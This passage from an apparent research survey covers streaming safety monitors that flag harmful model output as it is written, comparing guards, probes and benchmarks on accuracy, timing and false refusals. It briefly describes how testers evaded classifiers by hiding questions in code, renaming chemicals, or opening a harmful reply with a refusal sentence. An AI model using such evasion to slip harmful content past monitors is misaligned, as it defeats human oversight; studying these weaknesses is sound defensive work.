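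The stricter gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78% of all calls. Blocking 78% of calls at random would leave about 10 of the 45 attacks if each needed one call, or about 2 if each needed two, assuming the agent never retried. The drop in successful attacks is therefore weak evidence that the judge detected them. In the 560 office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate, yet the stricter gate blocked 85% of calls and cut task completion from 26.4% to 16.3%. The lighter gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant.

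Blocking also caused some attacks. When 389 episodes were rerun with and without the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only without it and 5 only with it. For the lighter gate, 29 succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Replaying the ungated runs would have missed the attacks that happened only with a gate.

### Certifying the whole system

Testing the model and its guard together avoids this problem. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) does this for a system that writes text one claim at a time, where a claim is roughly a sentence. After each claim, a guard model scores the reply so far. If the reply looks too risky, the system deletes the latest claim and writes another. The system must hold each claim back until it passes.

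To compute the certificate, Kang and colleagues run the system on a set of prompts, average the guard's risk scores, and calculate an upper bound on the average risk for similar prompts. If the average score on 300 prompts were zero, the bound at 95% confidence would be about 1%. Certifying an average risk of at most 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 prompts, also with an average score of zero.

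The system was tested on two sets of harmful requests, with added text designed to defeat the model's safety training. Every configuration certified for a 10% limit stayed below it. Each reply took less than 5 seconds, compared with more than 40 for writing ten replies and choosing the safest.

Kang and colleagues also state a theorem that deleting and rewriting claims has the same effect as writing complete replies and discarding those the guard rejects. This is false if the system goes back only one claim at a time. Suppose the model opens with claim A or claim B equally often, and the guard accepts both. The guard then accepts every continuation of A but only 10% of the continuations of B. If the system discarded rejected replies after they were complete, 1 in 11 of the remaining replies would begin with B. If it rewrites only the second claim until the guard accepts one, half of the replies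 begin with B, because B's 90% prefix risk has no effect on whether B is kept.

The certificate doesn't rely on that theorem, but it measures risk by the guard's own score. So a harmful reply that the guard scores as safe passes the filter and counts as safe in the certificate.

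## How early can harm be recognized in streamed text?

Early monitors for streamed text reused classifiers trained on finished replies. Those classifiers make far more mistakes on unfinished replies, so researchers in 2025 and 2026 trained monitors on prefixes. Some of these monitors flag text that is already harmful, while others flag replies that will probably become harmful.

### Why classifiers trained on finished replies fail

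Li and colleagues trained four models on finished replies and then ran each one on every prefix of new replies. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of harmful replies caught):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the average of this score for harmful replies and the equivalent score for harmless ones.

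| Model | Macro F1 on finished replies | Macro F1 on prefixes | Harmless replies stopped when run on prefixes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT (0.4 billion parameters) | 96.4% | 93.2% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 95.7% | 88.8% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98.2% | 87.8% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.8% | 78.6% | 36.8% |

The largest model lost the most accuracy. On prefixes it still caught 98% of harmful replies, but it stopped 37% of harmless ones, compared with 7% when it read them whole. This is partly because false alarms accumulate over repeated checks. A prefix can also look more harmful than the full reply. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a monitor that stops at the word "overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses.

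Yu and colleagues found the same problem in other developers' guard models. WildGuard-7B had an F1 of 95% on finished replies from the researchers' test set, StreamSafe. When it checked StreamSafe replies sentence by sentence, it flagged 45% of the safe ones at least once.

Guards trained only on finished replies can also raise alarms late. Yu and colleagues trained one version of their own guard, SentGuard, only on finished replies. It caught 61% of the harmful replies in the WildGuardTest test set within the first two sentences. A version also trained on partial replies caught 89%. Their comparison doesn't include false alarms, so part of the gain may come from flagging more replies overall, harmful or not.

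### Labeling the harmful words

To train a monitor on prefixes, a developer needs to know where the harm is in each reply, but most datasets label only whole replies. Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a dataset of 29,000 pairs of prompts and replies that labels individual sentences and words. A language model first labels each sentence as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, a program then marks content words such as nouns and verbs as harmful, but not words like "of" and "the". The method is crude, since even "kitchen" counts as harmful in a harmful sentence. Li and colleagues chose it after checking two alternatives by hand and finding their labels worse. One alternative was to ask a strong language model to pick out the harmful words.

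Their Streaming Content Monitor gives each token a harm score as the reply grows. During training, a second scorer judges the complete reply. Training minimizes a loss with three parts:

L = α · L_tok + (1 − α) · L_hol + β · L_logic

L_tok penalizes wrong scores for tokens, L_hol penalizes wrong judgments of whole replies, and L_logic penalizes a harmful verdict on the whole reply when no token has a high score. If h is the score of the whole reply and m is the highest token score, then

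L_logic = −log(1 − h + h · m)

For example, if h is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the penalty is about 1.27. If m rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to about 0.09. When h is 0, the penalty is zero regardless of the token scores, so it mainly discourages misses. In the 7-billion-parameter monitor, the penalty raised the share of harmful replies caught from 92% to 97%, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.7% to 2.3%.

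The monitor stops a reply once it has flagged k tokens as harmful. As k increased, precision rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall fell from 99% to 91%. The flagged tokens don't have to be consecutive and the count never resets, so a long harmless reply is more likely to be stopped by mistake than a short one.

With the best k, the 7-billion-parameter monitor had a macro F1 of 97.5%, compared with 78.6% for the same base model trained on finished replies. The monitor stopped about half of the harmful replies within their first 10% and more than 80% within their first 30%. On average, it flagged a harmful reply after 18% of the text, which is about 75 words, or nearly four sentences, for a harmful reply of average length in FineHarm (about 416 words).

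The monitor can clear a harmless reply only by reading it to the end, and the F1 score includes those complete readings, so this result doesn't mean that 18% of a reply is enough to classify it.

### Detecting harm or forecasting it

Another approach is to find the token at which the text becomes unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen Team locates this token in training data. For each prefix of a harmful reply, several language models write continuations, and a guard model judges the completed replies. The guard flags the prefix if it considers at least 85% of these replies unsafe or controversial, a threshold that agreed well with human labels. A larger model then judges the prefix alone, with instructions not to guess what comes next. The boundary is the first token at which both models flag the prefix. The monitor, Qwen3Guard-Stream, learns to flag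 that token and every later one.

The second test is needed because the first measures risk, and a prefix can be risky before it contains anything harmful. Kavumba and colleagues give the example "To build a bomb, first you must". A boundary detector may still label this prefix safe, but their monitor, StreamGuard, should already give it a high score. StreamGuard learns to estimate a prefix's risk by predicting the average harm score of sampled continuations. For each training prefix, four models each wrote four continuations, and a version of Qwen3Guard scored all 16.

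Kavumba and colleagues compared the two monitors on 813 harmful replies in which the first unsafe sentence was known. They counted an alarm as on time if it came before the end of that sentence. They measured false alarms on a separate set of harmless replies worded similarly to dangerous ones.

| Monitor (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
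| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |

StreamGuard caught more of the harmful replies than Qwen3Guard-Stream, but this test doesn't show that it caught them sooner. Of the replies that each monitor flagged at any point, StreamGuard flagged 97.4% on time and Qwen3Guard-Stream 97.6%. An alarm at the start of the unsafe sentence counts the same as one at its last word, so these percentages can't show whether one monitor was a few words faster.

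A forecast also depends on which models write the continuations and how the continuations' scores are combined. Kavumba and colleagues got an on-time rate of 93.8% using only Llama 3 8B, but 85.9% using only Qwen2.5 7B. One model may steer a dangerous opening to a safe ending where another continues it harmfully, so the same prefix can get different labels. Labeling each prefix by its most harmful continuation instead of the average raised the on-time rate to 95.1%, but also raised false alarms to 6.8%.

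Harm detection is slightly less accurate on unfinished text. Across six test sets, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard averaged an F1 of 83.6% when it read finished replies, while the streaming version averaged 80.4% and StreamGuard 81.9%.

### Deciding after ten tokens

ProbGuard, the text monitor trained on sampled continuations, uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens and can decide after only ten tokens. Huang and colleagues tested it on 200 harmful prompts with six jailbreak techniques, which are ways to get around a model's safety training. Without a monitor, the attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 54% of the time on one half of the prompts and 38% on the other. ProbGuard reduced the average success rate to 0.75%, compared with 2.42% for Llama Guard 3, the best alternative.

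All 200 prompts were harmful, so a monitor that stopped every reply after ten tokens would have scored perfectly. Huang and colleagues report no false-alarm rate on harmless requests. ProbGuard is probably more selective than such a monitor, since its estimates closely matched the sampled risks in a separate test. But the prompts in that test also came from safety datasets, so the results don't measure how often ProbGuard would interrupt ordinary users.

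The ten-token limit also puts boundary detectors at a disadvantage. Qwen3Guard-Stream let through 17% of the attacks on the first half of the prompts, but many of those replies may not have contained anything unsafe yet.

Reading the probabilities helped ProbGuard less than training on sampled risk did. When Huang and colleagues trained a version that saw only the chosen tokens, its error (Brier score) on one set of prompts for Qwen3-8B was 0.0159, slightly above the full version's 0.0141 and far below that of any existing monitor. The probabilities helped more on Llama 3, which wasn't used to train these versions. The error there was 0.0227 with the probabilities and 0.0286 without them. Lengthening the prefix from five to 20 tokens reduced ProbGuard's error only from 0.0174 to 0.0157.

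### Waiting for a sentence or a second opinion

SentGuard checks a reply one sentence at a time. Yu and colleagues trained it on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the first harmful sentence. Averaged over five test sets, it caught 90.5% of harmful replies within the first two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point. This false-alarm rate ranged from 4.5% on WildGuardTest to 15.2% on Safe-RLHF.

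One of the five sets was StreamSafe, which Yu and colleagues built alongside SentGuard's training data. On the other four, SentGuard caught an average of 91% of harmful replies within two sentences, compared with 78% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and both flagged about 8% of safe replies.

False alarms can be much more common on sensitive topics. Wang, Shen and colleagues tested monitors on four sets of requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. With the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream as the monitor, 28% of the replies counted as wrongly refused, compared with 11% for the 8-billion-parameter version.

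The FreoStream system adds a slower second check. When the monitor flags a token, another version of the guard predicts how the reply will continue, reasons about the whole reply, and gives its own verdict. The system stops the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe". The second check cut wrongful refusals from 28.7% to 7.2%, while the jailbreak success rate rose from 12.0% to 12.5%. But the model keeps writing during the second check, so without a buffer the user sees more of a harmful reply before it stops.

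### Anthropic's deployed classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting monitor that Anthropic built for its Claude models. One classifier reads the user's input, and another scores the reply after every token. The system covers only information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its training data comes from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content.

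The output classifier predicts whether the complete reply will be harmful. In training, every prefix of a harmful reply is therefore labeled "harmful", even if the prefix is just the word "The". Kavumba and colleagues object that such labels are wrong for neutral openings, but the errors tend to average out because harmless replies also begin with "The". The score that minimizes the standard loss is the fraction of training replies with that opening that are harmful, which is the prefix risk in the training data. Sampling many continuations of each prefix estimates the risk with less noise but takes more computation.

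Training gradually shifts from using the classifier's current score to using its highest score so far. Scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 then count as 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how Anthropic uses the classifier, since one high score permanently stops the reply.

Outside testers spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking an early version of the classifier system. None of them found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all ten test questions, but this version would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. One report seemed to contain such a jailbreak, but a software fault had let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged the reply.

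Sharma and colleagues also measured what each classifier contributed on a sample of the testers' attacks. With Claude's safety training alone, about 14% succeeded. The input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

An improved system for blocking chemical weapons content reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 additional refusals. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

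*The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports that Anthropic deployed Constitutional Classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In the later system, a low-compute probe of the model's internal activity screens all traffic, and stronger classifiers examine whatever it flags. Anthropic estimates that this adds about 1% to computation, and over one month the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. *PGuard* (2026) also adds a monitor to an existing model without changing the model. One version scores each token position independently, while others track how the risk develops across positions.

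### What counts as early

The F1 scores of streaming monitors contain almost no information about how early they detect harm. In *NExT-Guard* (2026), for example, a reply counts as unsafe if the monitor raises an alarm at any point, so an alarm on the last token scores as well as one on the first.

Measures of timing can also disagree. For example, suppose two replies each have 400 tokens, with 20 tokens per sentence. In the first, the harm begins at token 201 and the alarm comes at token 210. In the second, the harm begins at token 1 and the alarm comes at token 100. The second alarm is earlier as a share of the reply, at 25% compared with 53%, but by then a reader has seen 100 harmful tokens, compared with only 10 in the first reply. Only the first alarm is on time by Kavumba and colleagues' definition, and neither comes within the first two sentences of its reply.

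SentGuard's results on harmful replies show a similar conflict. The last column below is a rough calculation from the number of tokens that stopping early saved:

| Test set | Average sentence of first alarm | Share of reply read | Tokens read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BeaverTails | 1.98 | 26.7% | 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 1.08 | 18.7% | 21 |
| XSTest | 1.29 | 7.2% | 20 |
| StreamSafe | 1.68 | 9.0% | 16 |
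| WildGuardTest | 2.58 | 4.7% | 22 |

SentGuard detected harm after the smallest share of the reply on WildGuardTest, but also after the most sentences. It read about as many tokens there as on BeaverTails, where the replies are much shorter. The Streaming Content Monitor's average of 18% also depends on the length of FineHarm's replies, so it isn't comparable with percentages from other test sets.

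For someone reading the text as it appears, the delay between the start of harmful content and its detection matters most, but measuring that delay requires knowing exactly where the harmful content starts. The test set that Kavumba and colleagues used marks only the first unsafe sentence, which is the reply's first sentence in 91% of cases. Such a sentence often opens with harmless words, so they measured detection relative to the end of that sentence.

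A monitor's checking interval can also set a minimum delay. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails toolkit checks streamed replies in chunks of 200 tokens by default. The harmful replies from BeaverTails average about 87 tokens, so most would probably end before filling the first chunk.

Anthropic's test with outside testers measured how much harmful information the model revealed. An attack succeeded if the answer scored at least half as high for relevant detail as an unprotected model's answer. By this standard, an alarm halfway through a reply can be early enough if the crucial details come later. The standard suits weapons instructions, which are less useful when incomplete, but it is less suited to insults, where a single line can cause all the harm.

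### Which harms the tests contain

These tests mostly use harms that a judge can recognize by reading one conversation. The Qwen Team sorts harmful replies into eight categories: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, political misinformation and copyright violations. StreamSafe also has eight categories. FineHarm combines harmful replies from an existing safety dataset with replies from a model without safety training, which three moderation services labeled by majority vote.

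Copyright violations were rare in the Qwen Team's test data, and its guard for finished replies classified them less accurately than other harms. They may also be hard to catch early, because a few copied words look like ordinary text and the evidence grows only as the match gets longer.

The categories fit the lender's rules poorly. "Personal information" would cover the customer's file in Rule A, but the file's text is the same whether or not the address is approved, so a monitor that reads only the text would have to flag both emails or neither. "Unethical acts" includes discriminatory language, but the refusal that breaks Rule D may not contain any. And no category covers missing text, such as the receipt that Rule C requires or the medical chatbot's warning.

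## Do early alarms respond to the reply or to the request?

Most monitors for streamed text read the user's request along with the reply. In the usual test sets, nearly every harmful reply answers an openly harmful request and is harmful from the start. A monitor could therefore score well and raise alarms very early by classifying the request alone.

An early alarm that responds only to the request would add little, because a check on the request could do the same job before the model had written anything. It would also stop refusals of harmful requests and miss harm that follows an innocent question. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into synthesis instructions several paragraphs in.

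### Where the harm begins

Kavumba and colleagues timed alarms with a test in which 91% of the harmful replies are unsafe from the first sentence. The test doesn't penalize early alarms, so a monitor that stopped every reply at its first token would have a perfect on-time rate.

Training data can have the same bias. Lenin and colleagues first trained their streaming monitor, HaloGuard 2.0, on 478,532 replies, 144,721 of them harmful. Only 2.2% of the harmful replies contained any harmless text before the harm, because models that comply with a harmful request tend to start answering immediately. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI security lab, describes the same pattern in existing safety datasets.

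In Li and colleagues' dataset, FineHarm, harmful words are spread roughly evenly through the harmful replies, which is compatible with harm starting early. They conclude that a monitor is unlikely to learn a shortcut based on position, but they counted all the harmful words, and the onset depends only on the first. About 46% of the sentences in these replies are harmful, and the average reply has 21 sentences. If the harmful sentences were scattered at random, at least one of the first three would be harmful in 84% of replies (1 − 0.54³).

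The labeling method may also make the spread look more even than it is, because it counts every content word in a harmful sentence as harmful, wherever the dangerous details are. Ant Group's researchers checked FineHarm's word labels by hand and found substantial noise.

*Kelp* (2025), which describes another streaming monitor, reports that most harmful replies in its training data open harmlessly. The paper used a language model to find the first harmful word, and locating harm by word rather than by sentence may explain part of the disagreement. In "Sure, here is how to pick a lock", the first harmful word is arguably the sixth, but the first sentence is already unsafe.

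### How far the request alone would get

A monitor that flagged every reply to a harmful request in FineHarm would catch 98.8% of the harmful replies (12,677 of 12,837), but it would also flag 37.5% of the harmless ones (6,091 of 16,245). Its macro F1 would be about 78%. Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor scores 97.5%, which judging requests alone can't explain.

It might explain the score of a weaker classifier. Li and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter classifier for finished replies, when run on prefixes, had almost exactly the same detection and false-alarm rates as this hypothetical monitor, though this may be a coincidence. They mention only the reply as the classifier's input, so it may have had to infer the request from the reply's wording.

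In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers with and without the reply. They collected answers from seven open-weight models to about 6,000 prompts, roughly half of them labeled malicious, and had a language model judge each answer. Only 3.7% of the answers were harmful. The prompt's label matched the answer's label in 50.5% of cases, and almost all the mismatches were safe answers to prompts labeled malicious. Many of these prompts were attempts to override a model's instructions rather than requests for dangerous information, which probably made mismatches more common.

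Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on prompts and answers together, then tested them twice, once without the answers. They measured performance by AUPRC, which summarizes precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 0.036, the share of harmful answers in the test set.

| Classifier | AUPRC, request only | AUPRC, request and reply | Correct alarms, request only | Correct alarms, request and reply |
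| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.444 | 0.683 | 46.5% | 64.4% |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.459 | 0.646 | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| WildGuard | 0.379 | 0.685 | 49.0% | 57.6% |
| LAYA | 0.510 | 0.706 | 47.8% | 60.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.052 | 0.885 | 7.1% | 74.9% |

For four of the classifiers, the request alone gave more than half of the full score. Llama Guard 3 seems to rely almost entirely on the reply, but its request-only score is a poor measure of how informative the requests are, since the other four got far more from the same requests. It may perform poorly when the reply is missing. A classifier trained only on requests would be a fairer baseline and might do better than any of these, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge.

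### Two replies to the same request

A more direct test gives the monitor a harmful and a harmless reply to the same request. Lenin and colleagues built 332 such pairs, in which the harm starts partway through the harmful reply. The first version of HaloGuard 2.0 flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. On the harmful replies, its first alarm came a median of 40 tokens before the harm started.

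This version of the monitor must have made some use of the replies, although the request seems to have had more influence on its verdicts. If it had ignored the replies, it would have given both members of every pair the same verdict. Instead, it gave different verdicts in 46 pairs, and each time it flagged only the harmful reply. Lenin and colleagues conclude that it was judging the request because it never flagged the harmless reply alone, but that result is evidence that it used the replies.

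To correct this, Lenin and colleagues wrote 106,043 new training replies in which every harmless reply had a harmful counterpart to the same request. About half of the harmful ones opened harmlessly. Two earlier attempts show how easily a monitor can learn something else instead:

- Relabeling 19,033 borderline replies as safe, without harmful counterparts, halved the false-alarm rate but cost 17 percentage points of recall. The monitor had begun to treat whole topics as safe.
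- When different models wrote the harmful and harmless replies, the share of pairs handled correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but the average F1 on six standard benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. The monitor may have learned to recognize the models' writing styles.

The released monitor averages the weights of the original and a version retrained on the new replies. Its average F1 on the six benchmarks was 83.6%, up from 72.8%, with 38% fewer false alarms. The gains were largest on two benchmarks made up mostly of safe replies to harmful-sounding requests. Some of the improvement may not carry over to other data, because Lenin and colleagues designed the new replies partly around the monitor's errors on these same benchmarks.

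Averaging also weakened the detection of harm that starts midway through a reply. In an earlier round of training, the retrained version alone had a recall of 72.6% on these replies, compared with 47.6% for the averaged version. But the averaged version had the higher benchmark F1 (81.0% against 76.3%), so a developer choosing by that score would have picked the version that missed more of these replies.

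StreamSafe, the test set that Yu and colleagues built for SentGuard, also contains safe and unsafe replies to the same requests. Existing monitors did much worse on it than on Safe-RLHF, a standard set:

| Monitor | Harmful replies caught in first sentence, Safe-RLHF → StreamSafe | Safe replies flagged, Safe-RLHF → StreamSafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | 76.5% → 25.7% | 15.3% → 12.6% |
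| WildGuard (7B) | 93.3% → 48.5% | 26.0% → 45.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 80.6% → 41.9% | 15.2% → 59.4% |

Besides the pairing, the two sets differ in that StreamSafe includes the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and a model may discuss a harmful request at length before declining it. Such reasoning could delay correct alarms and cause false ones, even in a monitor that bases its alarms on the reply.

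### Harm after a long harmless opening

Ant Group's researchers built SingStreamBench to test whether a monitor stays silent until the harm begins. They varied ordinary requests and replies in several ways. In some examples, a model refuses a harmful request or continues a harmless opening safely. In others, background information or a disclaimer comes before the harmful text, or the user asks one harmful question among several harmless ones. A language model labeled each reply sentence by sentence, always reading from the beginning, to find where it became unsafe. The main version has 210 examples, and people checked all of them.

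The numbers below are token-level AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful token gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Monitor | FineHarm | SingStreamBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | 0.955 | 0.868 |
| Kelp, as rebuilt by Ant Group | 0.951 | 0.909 |
| Anthropic's later classifier, as rebuilt by Ant Group | 0.956 | 0.953 |
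| SingProbe | 0.955 | 0.960 |

The four monitors score almost the same on FineHarm, but their scores differ by up to nine points on SingStreamBench. Qwen3Guard-Stream still usually distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones, with an AUC of 0.962 for whole replies, so its main weakness was locating the harm.

SingProbe has an advantage because the same team built both it and the benchmark. Its training data pairs harmful requests with both harmful replies and refusals. The two rebuilt monitors were trained on the same data, so their lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream may come as much from the data as from their design.

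### Why the opening words are informative

An early alarm can also respond to the reply, because the first few words often show whether the model is refusing or complying. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, a user asks how to get into a neighbor's Wi-Fi. One model begins with "I can't help" and another with "Sure!".

Suppose a model writes 100 replies to a harmful request, and 10 of them are harmful. Ten replies open with "Sure", and nine of those turn out harmful. The other 90 open with a refusal, and one of those turns out harmful. The risk is 10% before the reply starts, 90% after "Sure", and about 1% after a refusal. A monitor that judges only the request would have to treat all 100 replies alike.

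Mishra and colleagues found a similar effect when they gave their classifiers partial replies. With the first 30% of the reply, the classifiers reached about 85–95% of their AUPRC on full replies. For four of the five classifiers, most of the improvement over seeing only the request came within the first 10% of the reply.

Anyone who knows that a monitor relies on the opening of a reply can exploit that reliance. Lenin and colleagues report that users could get past an earlier version of their monitor by making a harmful reply begin with one sentence of refusal. In response, they added training data containing replies that refuse first and then comply.

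### False alarm or correct forecast?

An alarm raised before the harmful passage begins might be a reaction to the request or to an alarming word, or it might be a correct forecast. *NExT-Guard* describes a timing study in which people marked the first unsafe token in each of 300 replies, chosen because the harmful passage was easy to locate. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor both raised alarms near the start of the reply far more often than people marked unsafe tokens there. *NExT-Guard* attributes this to overfitting to individual keywords. In some of its examples, Qwen3Guard-Stream raised the alarm too early even when it saw only the reply, so the request can't have caused those alarms.

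Comparing alarms with human labels can't show whether an early alarm was a good forecast. Li and colleagues describe a reply that first calls poaching illegal and damaging, then says "However" and gives step-by-step instructions for it. An alarm at "However" would come before the instructions, but that word may already have made them likely.

A developer could check an early alarm by sampling continuations from the point where it fired. If most of them are harmful, the alarm was a correct forecast. If only one in 20 is, the alarm was probably premature, even if the original reply did turn harmful.

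Ant Group's researchers tested SingProbe on 500 harmless reply openings. They recorded its score at the end of each opening, then sampled eight continuations of each. About 2% of continuations were harmful in the group with the lowest scores and 43% in the group with the highest, so the score predicted harm that had not yet appeared in the text. But the openings answered different requests, so a score that only measured how dangerous the request was could have produced the same pattern.

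A second experiment comes closer to separating the effect of the reply from that of the request. The researchers took 16 harmless openings that could lead to either outcome and sampled 24 extensions of each, all 64 tokens long. They scored the extensions with SingProbe and sampled eight continuations of each extension. About 76% of the continuations were harmful. Discarding the half of the extensions with the highest scores reduced this to 53%, while discarding half at random made almost no difference. Differences between the 16 requests may still account for some of the drop. Some extensions may also have already contained harmful text, in which case SingProbe was detecting harm rather than predicting it.

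A cleaner test would compare several harmless openings to the same request. If the monitor scores openings higher when they more often lead to harm, it must be using the reply. The openings would have to come from replies that a model wrote naturally. Lenin and colleagues generated the harmless openings and harmful continuations in their new training replies separately, so an opening may contain no clue to what follows. In that case, even an ideal forecaster would appear to raise the alarm late.

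The continuations should also come from the model that the monitor will guard. In Mishra and colleagues' data, 509 prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, but only 18 drew one from all seven, and 159 from just one. An alarm based on the request alone could therefore correctly predict a harmful answer from one model and be a false alarm for another.

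## Do hidden states and written reasoning give earlier warning?

Most of the monitors compared so far read only words. A provider that runs its own model can also read the numbers the model computes as it writes (its hidden states, or activations) and the reasoning many models write before they answer. Either might indicate that a reply will be harmful before the harmful words appear.

### Reading a model's activations

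A language model processes text in layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer's list determines the probabilities of the next token. A *linear probe* turns a list like this into a single score:

z = w · h + b

Here h is the list for the latest token. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight in w, then adds the products and a constant b to get z. Developers leave the guarded model unchanged and set the probe's weights using examples labeled harmful or harmless, so that a high z indicates harm.

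Activations may contain information that the visible text lacks because the model uses them to choose its next words. After writing "There are two things to know first", one model could continue with a warning and another with instructions, and their activations may already differ. In principle, anyone with a copy of the model could recompute its activations from the text, but an ordinary text monitor has no copy and must estimate how this particular model is likely to continue. Even a perfect probe couldn't predict harm better than the exact prefix risk does.

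The clearest advantage of probes is that they add little to the cost of running a model. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues estimate that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check a larger Claude model adds about 25% to the cost of running the larger model. Their probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the guarded model's size, with almost no extra computation. They tested it only on users' requests, including attacks by people who didn't know about the probe.

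*Stop Early, Spend Less* (2026) reports that a probe on one middle layer reproduced most of a strong guard model's decisions. The probe can therefore stand in for the guard and use less compute, but this result doesn't show that the probe detects harm any sooner.

### A cheap probe in front of a larger classifier

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers checked the request and the reply separately. Testers later got past them by scattering a forbidden question through computer code, or by having the model use harmless-sounding names for dangerous chemicals. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Sharma et al., 2026) describes a later system that evaluates the reply together with the request and uses a probe to limit the computation required.

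This probe reads every layer of the model. During training, it averages its scores over the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging the scores over 16 tokens prevents false alarms from isolated spikes. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores 10, the average is still about −3. But averaging delays correct alarms. If the scores jump from −4 to 4 at the first harmful token and stay there, the average doesn't rise above zero until the ninth. In use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

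As with the first output classifier, even the harmless opening of a harmful reply has the label "harmful" in training. To keep the probe from learning that such openings are harmful, Sharma and colleagues weight the loss at each position by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ), summed over all positions s

with τ = 1. Suppose the averaged scores at three points in a harmful reply are −4, −4 and 3. The third point gets 99.8% of the weight, so the low scores before it cost almost nothing. If a harmless reply has the same three scores, the high one again gets nearly all the weight, and the penalty for it is large.

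This training teaches the probe to detect harm rather than forecast it. Sharma and colleagues consider two replies that share a harmless opening, but only one turns harmful. An unweighted loss would push the opening's score toward 50%, which they treat as a mistake because the opening is harmless. But 50% is also the opening's prefix risk in this example. Their first output classifier was trained to make such forecasts, while the new probe learns to keep its score low until the harm appears.

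The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Combining them helps because their errors overlap less than those of two separate classifiers. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the larger classifier received about 110 queries for every one that the system flagged for refusal.

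In this comparison with three earlier designs, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons.

| Design | Computation, relative to the first design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Testers' queries | Real queries refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
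| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last design saves a lot of computation, but the evidence that it is also the most robust is weak. Only one serious vulnerability was found in 198,000 queries. At the first design's rate, that many queries would have revealed about four, and at the second's about two, so the lower number could be luck. No attack on the last design got detailed answers to all eight questions.

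The results also don't show how early the probe raises an alarm, because Sharma and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the alarm came at any point in the reply, even at the last token. By that measure, a probe reading all layers missed about 1.4% of attacks on a set of about 7,000 recorded attack exchanges.

A lightweight first stage also limits what the whole system can catch, because the larger classifier never receives exchanges that the probe lets through. *PGuard* confirms this in a test where adding a reasoning model as a second stage improved results only by removing false alarms.

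### Harm without harmful words

Some replies are dangerous even though no single phrase gives them away, such as a sympathetic message that gradually encourages self-harm. *AERIC* (2026) describes a monitor for such cases that combines three linear probes:

g = f − αc + βr

- f is high when harmful text is about to begin. In training, the correct answer is "yes" if the first harmful token is at most a fixed number of tokens ahead.
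- c is high when the reply looks supportive or cautious, so it lowers the total.
- r is high when the activations have moved away from those of the request in a direction typical of harmful replies. The probe learns this direction from pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same request.

The constants α and β weight the second and third probes, and a running average smooths the result. The three probes have 387 trainable parameters in total. The monitor increased generation time by 2.3%, compared with 79.4% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream.

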